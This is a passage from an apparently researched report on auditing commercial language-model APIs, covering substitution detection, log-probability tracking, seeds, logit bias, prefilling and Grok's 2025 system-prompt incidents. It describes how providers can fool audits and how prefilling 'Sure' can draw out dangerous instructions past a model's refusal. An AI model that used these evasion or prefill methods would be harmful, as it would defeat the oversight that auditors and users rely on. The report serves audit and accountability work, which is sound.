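|---|---|---|
| Samples from the endpoint, and complete knowledge of P | √n / ε² | 36,000 |
| Samples from both, neither distribution known | the larger of n^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and √n / ε² | 55,000 |
| Samples and probabilities from both | 1 / ε | 10 |

For answers of 50 tokens, n is above 10²⁵⁵. That makes the sample-only bounds hopeless and leaves the last row unchanged.

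The last row holds because a single answer whose probabilities under P and Q differ is enough to tell the models apart. If P and Q are ε apart, the answers that are more probable under Q than under P have a total probability of at least ε under Q. Each answer drawn from the endpoint therefore has at least a chance ε of being one whose probabilities differ. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, 3/ε draws include such an answer with 95% probability, which is 30 draws in the example.

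An auditor who has the reference model's weights needs only the lowest grade of log-probability access to check which model is answering, because they can compute the reference model's log probability for the endpoint's answer themselves. An auditor without the weights has to get both models' log probabilities from endpoints, which requires scoring access or, for short answers, top-k log probabilities.

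The log probabilities from a single model fluctuate slightly between identical queries, for reasons the next section explains, so the auditor has to distinguish a small, harmless distance ε₁ from a larger one ε₂. With probabilities, even slightly noisy ones, this takes on the order of 1/(ε₂ − ε₁)² queries, which still doesn't depend on n. With samples alone, the number of queries grows almost as fast as n. These are worst-case bounds. Tests that use only text can do much better, because language models concentrate their probability on a few tokens at each position and most changes to a model affect many answers at once.

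### Comparing answers as text

Gao and colleagues' test works as follows.

1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main experiments used 25 snippets from Wikipedia in five languages, with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the endpoint, at temperature 1, stopping each answer after 50 tokens.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
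4. Average these counts for pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the endpoint sample, and mixed pairs. The test statistic is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. It estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance, and is close to zero if the two distributions are equal.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recompute the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one.

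Suppose two reference answers match at 4 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 7, and a mixed pair at 4. The statistic is 4 + 7 − (2 × 4) = 3, because the endpoint's answers match each other more often than the reference's do. Gao and colleagues found something similar with Llama-3 8B hosted by Perplexity. Its three printed continuations of a passage about a book of film interviews all named St. Martin's Press and the year 1988, while those from the original weights differed from one another.

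At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked (altered to leave a statistical pattern in their text). It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit precision, a milder change. It always detected a swap between model families, but only about three quarters of swaps between two similar Llama models. Answers to the Wikipedia prompts were also enough to detect further training on computer code, so an auditor doesn't need to guess which subject a change concerned.

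The researchers then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had published, even though the researchers counted either of two common precisions as a match. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the output.

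*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports less success with the same test, which detected quantization less than 20% of the time on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Other text-based checks did worse. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were about 50% accurate on quantized versions, no better than guessing, although earlier work had reached about 98% in telling different models apart. When asked who made them, models gave at best their family and developer, and a false system prompt often changed the answer. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its quantized version scored 77.8%.

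Text tests can also wrongly flag honest providers. Cai and colleagues note that running the same model on different software can produce a large measured distance. According to *AgentProv* (2026), a provider's system prompt can distort the answers enough to make the claimed model look like a substitute. A positive result is therefore evidence that the service differs from the reference in some way, and the auditor still has to find the cause.

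### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much cheaper way to check whether an endpoint has changed. The auditor sends the letter "x", requests one output token with its top-k log probabilities, and repeats this to get N responses. They collect N more at a later date.

For each token that appears in any response, the auditor averages its log probability over the earlier responses and over the later ones. When a token is missing from one response's list, the method fills in the lowest log probability on that list, its upper limit. If ā₁ and ā₂ are a token's two averages and there are m tokens, the statistic is

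S = (1/m) Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|

The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the responses between the two dates, recomputes S after each shuffle, and rejects the hypothesis of no change if few shuffles give a value as large as the original S. Averaging is necessary because the numbers are never exactly the same twice.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 variants of five open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They made each variant by training a model for 1 to 512 more steps, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise. They compared tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a repeated 100-question algebra test. AUC, the measure in the table, is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

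| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for tracking and the algebra benchmark overlap a good deal, so the main reasons to prefer tracking are its lower cost and its sensitivity to the smallest changes. Tracking reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the algebra benchmark required the deletion of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing one in two. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a lighter form of further training that changes the weights much less. The variants did not include quantized models or altered system prompts.

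Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. With about 375,000 comparisons, an ordinary 5% threshold would have produced around 19,000 false alarms. They therefore flagged a change only when S rose at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the changes, 34 affected open-weight models.

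Nobody has confirmed these 37 changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it changes its service regularly. One of the 37 was probably a cosmetic change in how the software displays tokens, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. An alarm from tracking is therefore a reason to run a fuller test. Tracking can't detect a substitution that was in place before the first measurement.

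The larger obstacle is access to log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. Small restrictions can matter too. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which makes a one-token test more expensive on OpenRouter.

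### Newer tests that need no log probabilities from the endpoint

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, an overlapping team, get similar sensitivity from text alone by searching for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. Suppose a change to the model raises one of two tied logits by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability goes from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.001, the softmax divides the same gap by 0.001, and the probability goes from 50% to 99.995%, so a few answers are enough.

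With a method called B3IT, the auditor sends random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce different first tokens. Exact ties between the most likely tokens should almost never happen, but rounding and small hardware fluctuations make them common. The auditor then samples each kept prompt 50 times as a reference. To check the model later, the auditor sends five of these prompts three times each and sees whether both tokens still appear. On a set of altered open-weight models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while the best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same price.

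B3IT found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The test left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which excludes most flagship models. On two endpoints the method failed because the provider hid the reasoning, so the auditor could not see the model's first token. B3IT also needs a temperature at or near 0, but Claude Fable 5 accepts only 1.0. In a separate 23-day run on 53 endpoints, B3IT detected eight lasting changes, including the switch that Together AI had announced.

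B3IT detects changes but doesn't identify the model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) collected one-token answers to ten tasks in four languages from 165 models, for less than $35. To check a claimed identity, the auditor compares how often an endpoint gives each answer with the frequencies recorded for the claimed model. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed substitutions were equally common, each occurred 7.3% of the time, or 10.6% with only about 120 queries. Those rates are good enough to pick out endpoints for a closer look, but at the 7.3% rate an auditor who checked 165 honest endpoints would wrongly accuse about 12 of them.

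Another approach uses probabilities from the reference but not from the suspect. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, a study from the technology company Tencent, applied it to six companies that host models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They took 12 contexts, obtained the probabilities of the possible next tokens from DeepSeek's own API, and sent each context to each company 50 times for a one-token answer. From the counts, they estimated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

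D(Q‖P) = Σ q log(q / p)

where p is the reference's probability for a category of answer, q is the endpoint's, and the sum runs over the categories. Because random counts make the estimate positive even for a faithful endpoint, they simulated that case and subtracted the result.

DeepSeek's own endpoint, the control, scored −0.0007 and passed. All six hosting companies failed, with scores between 0.12 and 0.57. At 0.57, each answer on average makes the endpoint's own distribution 1.8 times as plausible as the reference's, so ten answers make it about 300 times as plausible. The lowest score came from an endpoint labelled as running at 8-bit precision. The test does not show whether a company used other weights, lower precision or different software. The scores also had little relation to accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so a high score does not mean worse service.

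This method suits auditors of resellers if the developer's own API returns log probabilities and can continue a supplied text. Anthropic's API returned no log probabilities when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025.

### Recognising a modified copy

An auditor may want to know whether a service runs a modified copy of a known model, for instance because an earlier audit found a fault in the original. *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (Kim and Lee, ICML 2026) examines how much an auditor can learn without choosing the prompts. The study tested 182 model variants from six families, using a measure based on the likelihood of the whole text. With one log probability per token, the AUC for recognising a model's descendants was between 0.85 and 1.00, even against other models from the same family.

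This signal collapsed without log probabilities, but comparing texts still worked if the auditor knew the prompts. Even with log probabilities, the method could not identify which descendant was running or reconstruct a family tree, and it failed when the provider used a system prompt designed to defeat it. Kim and Lee conclude that passive evidence can help auditors decide what to investigate but isn't strong enough for enforcement. They also propose one log probability per token as a transparency standard that would place little burden on providers.

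An auditor who can choose the prompts does not need log probabilities, at least for small models. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* compares a suspect model's text answers with a baseline from unrelated models. On more than 600 models with at most 4 billion parameters, it found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of those it flagged were derived. Reconstructing a whole family tree seems to require more access. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that the verifier can score any text under every model, which few commercial endpoints allow.

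### When the provider wants to pass the test

The methods so far work best when providers don't try to hide their changes. Cai and colleagues consider what a dishonest provider might do.

A provider can send only some requests to the cheaper model. If it sends a share s of requests there, the MMD statistic falls to s² times its value for a complete substitution, so a 20% share leaves only 4% of that value. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, when 20% of requests were substituted, Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint no more often than it would flag one serving only the advertised model.

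Examining answers one at a time loses less of the signal. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method that trains a classifier to flag answers that do not look like the claimed model's. Let p₀ be the share of genuine answers that it flags by mistake, q the share of the substitute's answers that it flags, and f the share it flags at the endpoint. The estimated share of substituted answers is

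ŝ = (f − p₀) / (q − p₀)

If p₀ is 5%, q is 65% and f is 17%, the estimate is 20%. An auditor who doesn't know the substitute can set q to 1 and get a lower bound, here about 13%. The researchers tested this method on mixtures they made themselves from 17 endpoints. The method fails when single answers from the claimed model are not distinctive, because q is then close to zero. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the models with this problem. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates the share from text, in simulations covering 240 pairs of claimed and substituted models.

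A provider can withhold log probabilities, or falsify them by letting a cheaper model write the answer and returning the genuine model's log probabilities. An auditor can check for this by repeating a prompt and counting the answers. If the endpoint reports a probability of 64.4% for "Yes" but only 50 of 100 answers begin with it, the gap is three standard errors. To pass this check while still reporting the genuine model's probabilities, the provider would have to choose tokens with those probabilities, which for a one-token answer amounts to running the genuine model.

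A provider may send queries that look like tests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Wu and colleagues point out that a provider can defeat any published set of test prompts by keeping a list of them. Secret prompts help only until the provider learns to recognise them. A provider can also train the substitute to imitate the genuine model's answers to known tests. The cheapest methods are the easiest to recognise, since few customers send the letter "x" every hour and request a single token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reply that treating test queries differently risks visible inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would hurt a provider more than an undisclosed update would.

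Auditors can make their queries harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test, as summarised in *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It then checks where the endpoint's answer ranks by probability among the local ones. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely. Because the endpoint receives each prompt only once, the auditor can use prompts that resemble ordinary users' requests. Mixing types of test also helps. In *Trust from afar*, which used the small model GPT-2, a system that switched models to pass one type of test failed on the first query from a mixture of types. Records of real users' traffic avoid the problem because they contain no test queries for the provider to recognise.

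| What the provider does | Checks that fail or weaken | Checks that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Quantizes the model | Style classifiers, benchmarks, often Model Equality Testing | Comparing log probabilities with a trusted copy |
| Substitutes some of the answers | Model Equality Testing | Judging answers one at a time, by text or log probabilities |
| Withholds log probabilities | Log probability tracking, passive screening | Model Equality Testing, B3IT, the KL test with a trusted reference |
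| Falsifies log probabilities | Log probability tracking, passive screening | Counting answers against the reported probabilities |
| Treats recognised tests differently | Any fixed set of prompts | Fresh, realistic prompts; records of users' traffic |

Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence available from software, but conclude that no software method reliably catches a determined provider. They therefore recommend trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can attest to which code and weights are running. In their test with an 8-billion-parameter model handling 64 requests at once, this reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. The provider has to install the system, and the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The auditor also needs a fingerprint of the audited weights to compare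 with the one the hardware reports.

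## What does control over randomness, tokens and the conversation add?

Even when auditors know which model is answering, they still have to show that a finding was not a fluke and work out what caused it. Some settings help by letting them fix the random draws, restrict the tokens or write part of the conversation. If a setting is missing, auditors can often compensate by running more queries, which can cost anywhere from a few dollars to many thousands.

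### Repeatability as evidence

Suppose an auditor reports that a model recommended a dangerous dose, and the provider sends the same question 20 times without getting that answer. This proves little, because if the model recommends the dose in 3% of its answers, a set of 20 will include no such answer more than half the time. If setting the seed reproduced outputs exactly, the provider could check with one query whether the model can give the answer. That query would not show how often the model gives it, because an auditor could try 10,000 seeds and report the only one that produced a bad answer. To estimate a rate, the auditor has to choose the seeds at random.

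Seeds are less reliable in practice. OpenAI promised in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all matched. It expected its updates to change the fingerprint a few times a year. For its demonstration, OpenAI requested a short news item about Mars five times, with the same seed and a temperature of 0. All five responses had the same fingerprint, but they contained four different texts. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, which covers OpenAI models on the Azure cloud, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when seed and fingerprint match, and that longer answers repeat less reliably. So if a provider fails to reproduce an answer with the auditor's seed, that does not show that the auditor made it up.

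An auditor without a seed can publish a rate with its margin of error and the full requests and responses, and a second tester can check the rate with a fresh sample. Repeating a test of 1,000 short answers costs about $3 at the prices assumed earlier. A seed is therefore convenient but not essential for most claims about rates. It matters more when a behaviour is so rare that a fresh sample would probably miss it.

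Seeds are much stronger evidence when someone has a trusted copy of the weights. Most serving software draws a token by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. The seed fixes those random numbers, so a verifier can feed a finished answer into the trusted copy and check whether the same seed would have produced the same token at each position. In *DiFR*, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the method could distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It also detected answers generated with a different seed, so it could probably expose an invented transcript. Differences between types of processor make small deviations harder to detect. For a closed model, the provider or someone it trusts with the weights would have to run the check.

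### Why identical queries get different answers

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, yet answers still vary. The best explanation is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025). Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the software orders its additions differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can produce slightly different logits at different times.

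Horace He asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When two tokens are almost tied, tiny numerical differences can change which one is chosen.

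When He used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of this software took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds normally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that the approach imposes a fixed slowdown no matter how few requests need to be repeatable. Providers therefore have to weigh repeatability against speed, and according to *GYROval* (2026), hosted endpoints currently don't guarantee identical answers.

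Numerical variation also affects answers at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation in token probabilities across several kinds of processor and batch sizes, and found that it can significantly change the text. Probabilities near 0 or 1 are the least sensitive, so a model's close decisions are the hardest to repeat, and these may be the ones an auditor most wants to reproduce.

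### Sharing the random draws

Seeds can also make comparisons more precise. Suppose an auditor sends a hiring model two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Let A be 1 if the model recommends the first applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be the same for the second. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if A and B tend to rise and fall together. In the earlier example, the model recommended one applicant in 50% of its answers and the other in 51%. With separate random draws the covariance is zero, the variance of the difference is 0.50, and the auditor needs about 39,000 answers for each name.

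Now suppose the model answers with a single token, yes or no, and both queries use the same random number between 0 and 1. The model recommends the first applicant if the number is below 0.50, and the second if it is below 0.51. The two answers differ only when the number falls between 0.50 and 0.51, which happens 1% of the time. This makes the covariance 0.245, so the variance of the difference falls to 0.0099 and about 780 pairs are enough.

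This is the ideal case, and an auditor with top-k log probabilities could read the same gap from two queries. An auditor has more use for shared draws when the answers are long, but they also work less well then, because once two answers differ by a word, the model is continuing two different texts and the same draws can lead to unrelated tokens.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of shared draws for comparing models. For two Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, shared draws reduced the number of answers needed by 40% on a set of computer science questions. The saving reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. The paper did not compare prompts, but changing one name usually alters a model's probabilities only a little, so the savings could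 be similar. An auditor who can't share draws would need up to four times as many answers to match these results, which would be practical for most audits.

Matching answers question by question, as described earlier, works on any endpoint. By Miller's formula, it halves the variance of the difference if the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5.

Without such matching, an audit can greatly overstate an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using names chosen to signal race and gender. In a side test with reworded instructions, applicants whose names signalled that they were Black appeared to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the two groups had received different applications, and on shared applications the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01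 points.

### Temperature and fixed versions

Auditors need control over temperature to match the settings of the product they are testing. Many also set it to 0 to reduce noise, which Miller advises against. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly across questions from one third to 1. At temperature 1, its average score is two thirds. At temperature 0, it always gives the likelier answer, so its average rises to three quarters. The variance between questions also rises about fivefold, and repeating the questions can't reduce it.

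If an endpoint allows only a temperature of 1, an auditor with top-k log probabilities can use the softmax formula to estimate how likely each possible first token would be at another temperature. An auditor who sees only text can find the most likely first token by asking the same question repeatedly. In the example about two medicines, where "Yes" has a probability of 64% and "No" 24%, around 15 answers would usually be enough. The change-detection test B3IT can't replace temperature control with so few queries, because it relies on tokens that are almost exactly tied.

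A fixed version is a model name that is supposed to refer to the same weights for as long as the provider offers it, whereas a general name switches to each new release. Fixed versions matter most when an audit lasts weeks. If an auditor tests one set of people's names in March and another in April, a model update in between can look like discrimination.

Auditors without a fixed version can alternate between the two sets of names, so that any update affects both equally. They can also repeat some questions at the start and end to check for changes. Both precautions cost little, but they protect only the comparison between the two sets. If the model changes halfway through, the overall rate is an average of two models. A fixed version name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour either, since the provider can still change the software and hardware. The name can even come to serve another model,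 as happened when Together AI redirected a Mistral endpoint. Once a provider retires a version, nobody outside can repeat the audit, and the saved records are the only evidence left.

### Logit bias

Logit bias can confine a model to a few answers. If an auditor adds the same large number to the logits of "A" and "B", nearly every answer will be one of the two, and the ratio between their probabilities will stay the same.

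A plain instruction often works nearly as well as control over tokens. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested twelve models, most of them built to make automated decisions, for demographic bias. Four of the models sometimes ignored the instruction to answer with a letter. When an answer repeated an option's full text instead, the researchers matched it to that option. They then had to discard at most 3.2% of these models' answers.

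Logit bias is harder to replace when a model keeps choosing a "don't know" option. In the same study, the commercial model Jev chose that option for 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, although its probabilities for the other options leaned towards the stereotype. Mozo Quesada and colleagues could see this because Jev returns probabilities. An auditor who receives only text could use logit bias to ban the "don't know" token and count which of the other answers the model chooses. They should also swap the order of the options, because doing so changed 72.6% of one model's choices in the study.

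A second use is to measure tokens that are missing from the top-k list. If an auditor adds b to a token's logit and its probability becomes p′, the original probability p follows from

p / (1 − p) = e^(−b) · p′ / (1 − p′)

In the medicines example, a bias of 3 raised the probability of "Sorry" to 0.399, which is odds of 0.664. Dividing by e³ gives odds of 0.033, or the original probability of 0.032. A token with a probability of one in a million would be far below the top 20 and probably take millions of answers to appear, but a bias of 14 would raise its probability to about 55%. The calculation works only if the endpoint computes log probabilities after applying the bias. It is seldom necessary for yes-or-no verdicts, which were almost always in the top 20 in Gulati and Wunder's tests.

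Logit bias can reveal probabilities even on an endpoint that returns only text. At temperature 0, the auditor increases the bias on the less likely of two answers until the model switches to it. The bias at that point equals the original gap between the two answers' logits. Finding it takes several queries per question, and providers have reason to dislike the technique because outsiders can use it to extract a model's parameters.

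Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, found a way to audit calibration with only one query per question. The model has to judge whether a statement is true and answer with one of two tokens. To test whether its probability for "true" is at least t, the auditor adds this bias to the "true" token:

b = −ln(t / (1 − t))

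For t = 0.9, the bias is about −2.2. If the model still answers "true" at temperature 0, its probability was at least 0.9.

The auditor divides the statements at random into groups and uses a different threshold for each. Suppose the model answers "true" to 400 of the 1,000 statements in a group with a threshold of 0.8, and 300 of those 400 are true. In another group of 1,000, with a threshold of 0.9, it answers "true" to 300 statements, and 240 of those are true. Subtracting the second result from the first suggests that the model gives about 100 statements per 1,000 a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and that 60 of them are true. If the model were well calibrated, about 85 would be true, so it is overconfident. The auditor repeats this for every pair of neighbouring thresholds and adds up the sizes of the gaps between the expected and actual numbers of true statements to get the overall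 calibration error.

Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, hiding the probabilities to imitate a restricted API. The method was much more accurate than asking the models to state their confidence. Searching for each hidden probability with repeated biased queries needed four or five queries per question to match it. With one query for each of 1,024 questions, the method also achieved over 98% of the improvement in calibration that full access to the probabilities would have given.

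The method converges more slowly than when the auditor can see the probabilities. In the paper's upper bounds, the squared error falls with the number of questions N as N^(−2/5) instead of N^(−2/3). Reducing the squared error tenfold would therefore take about 316 times as many questions instead of 32. The method works only for questions with two possible answers and needs both logit bias and a temperature of 0. For a model that reasons before answering, it would describe only the model's confidence after one particular line of reasoning.

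### Prefilling and edited conversations

Prefilling lets an auditor measure how a model continues an answer that begins in a particular way. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request almost every time, but starts one answer in 10,000 with "Sure". If it gives the dangerous instructions in 40% of those answers, then one answer in 25,000 starts with "Sure" and gives the instructions.

An auditor can estimate the 40% to within about 8 percentage points from 150 answers with "Sure" prefilled, which cost 45 cents at the earlier prices. A log probability, with logit bias if necessary, gives the chance of "Sure", and multiplying the two gives the rate of dangerous answers that begin with "Sure". Estimating that rate equally precisely by counting dangerous answers without the prefill would take about 2.5 million answers and $7,500. The rate is only a lower bound for the request as a whole, because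 dangerous answers can also begin with other words.

If the endpoint rejects prefilled text, the auditor can ask the model to begin with "Sure", but the model may not comply, and the extra instruction may change what it does next. The reliable alternative is to keep sampling until an answer happens to begin that way, which here takes 10,000 answers on average. People can also use prefilling and logit bias to weaken a model's safeguards, so providers have a legitimate reason to restrict them.

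Automated audits can combine the two controls to search for rare behaviour. *TokenBias*, a method in *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), prompts the model to list words associated with a behaviour such as deception and prefills the start of the list. It then scales the log probabilities for the next token and adds them to the logits at every step of later conversations. This requires log probabilities for the whole vocabulary, far more than the top 20. The resulting conversations can show an auditor what the behaviour looks like, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

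Prefilling is one case of a more general control, writing any part of a conversation. Models keep no memory between requests, so with many APIs the sender supplies the earlier conversation each time, including the model's answers. An auditor can take a recorded conversation in which a model gave bad financial advice, change the user's age from 75 to 35, and send both versions many times. If the rate of bad advice differs between them, age made a difference at that point in the conversation.

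Liao and colleagues ran a replay of this kind on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as a forced-choice test. They showed each model an AI agent's situation twice, once in full and once without the information that should not have influenced the agent, and asked whether the situation supported a proposed action. They compared the log probabilities of "yes" and "no". Other closed endpoints they tried returned no usable log probabilities, so an auditor would have to send each version to those endpoints many times and compare how often the model answers "yes".

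Some interfaces don't accept edited conversations. With these, the auditor can start a new conversation and try to steer it to the same point, but the model's answers will differ along the way. Any of those differences could explain the result. Pasting the old conversation into a single message keeps the words the same, but the model may treat its own earlier answers as quoted text.

A replay is most informative if it also reuses the random draws. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B write short census records for fictional people. They then changed a person's sex and had the model rewrite the rest of the record with the original draws. Income stayed the same or fell for most men changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most women changed to men. The original records did not show this pattern, because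 men and women had the same median income.

An ordinary seed isn't enough for this kind of replay, because it restarts the random draws from the beginning, while the edited answer resumes partway through. Chatzi and colleagues stored the state of the random number generator at every token, an option that commercial endpoints don't offer. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer draws that could have produced a finished text, but the method requires the model's probabilities.

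### Measuring with the settings that users get

Chatbot users don't choose the model's seed, bias its tokens or write the start of its answers. An audit meant to describe their experience should use the settings and model version they get. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests. They turned off reasoning for their main tests wherever they could, and found a slight advantage for Black applicants when models rated applications one at a time. In a smaller rerun with reasoning on, the advantage shrank towards zero.

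Each business that builds on an API can choose its own defaults, so no single set matters for every audit. An auditor of a pharmacy's chatbot needs the pharmacy's settings, and may have to ask for them. An auditor studying deliberate misuse has a different reason to go beyond the defaults. If every customer can prefill answers, any customer with bad intentions can elicit the behaviour that prefilling produces.

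| Control | To measure what users experience | To find causes or rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Vary it at random | Keep it fixed and change one thing |
| Temperature | Use the product's setting | Use 0 to find the most likely answer |
| Model version | Use the version that users get now | Use a fixed version to compare results over time |
| Logit bias | Use none, unless the product does | Force a choice or reveal unlikely tokens |
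| Prefilling | Use none, unless the product does | Start the answer in the way under study |
| Conversation | Use real or realistic ones | Replay a recorded one with a single change |

An audit of Jev at its normal settings would find that it almost always declines to guess about ambiguous cases, while an audit of its probabilities would find that it leans towards stereotypes. These findings are compatible. A business that keeps the "don't know" option mainly needs the first, and one that plans to remove that option needs the second.

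## What must an auditor know about system prompts, hidden reasoning and filters?

The system prompt, the hidden reasoning, the filters and any substitute model can all affect the answer a user gets. An auditor who sees only the final text can measure the rate of misbehavior but often can't tell which part caused it. The remedy depends on the cause, because a business can delete a line from its prompt in a minute, while a fault in the model may require further training.

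Suppose an auditor asks a pharmacy's chatbot 100 times which painkiller to take for a headache. It recommends the pharmacy's own brand 60 times and refuses to help 10 times. Any part of the system could have caused either result.

| Part of the system | Why it might favour the brand | Why it might refuse | What would tell the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The pharmacy told the model to promote the brand | The pharmacy ruled out medical advice | The full prompt, and answers with single lines removed |
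| Model | The training data praised the brand | Training made the model cautious about medicines | Answers from the same model without the prompt |
| Reasoning and tools | The model consulted the pharmacy's website | The model came to suspect misuse | The reasoning and the list of searches |
| Filter | It blocks answers that name rival products | It mistakes the question for a dangerous one | A code that marks a filter's refusal |
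| Second model | It has a preference that the first lacks | It is more cautious than the first | The name of the model that wrote each answer |

### What outsiders saw when Grok's prompt changed

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and a version of it replies to posts on the social network X. Its system prompt caused three public incidents in 2025.

In February, Grok briefly suppressed unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. According to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out. Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company was asking Grok to do.

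At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt for Grok on X, and Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. Users could see the strange replies but had to rely on xAI to explain them. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change instructed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, but The Decoder reported in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) that xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible.

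The third incident, in July, happened under the new policy. xAI blamed a series of antisemitic posts on prompt text that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison could not find that text in xAI's published prompt history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison explains that xAI was updating the repository by hand, and recommends that it publish each new prompt automatically when the prompt is deployed. An auditor who had trusted the repository would have ruled out the prompt as the cause and looked for a fault in the model.

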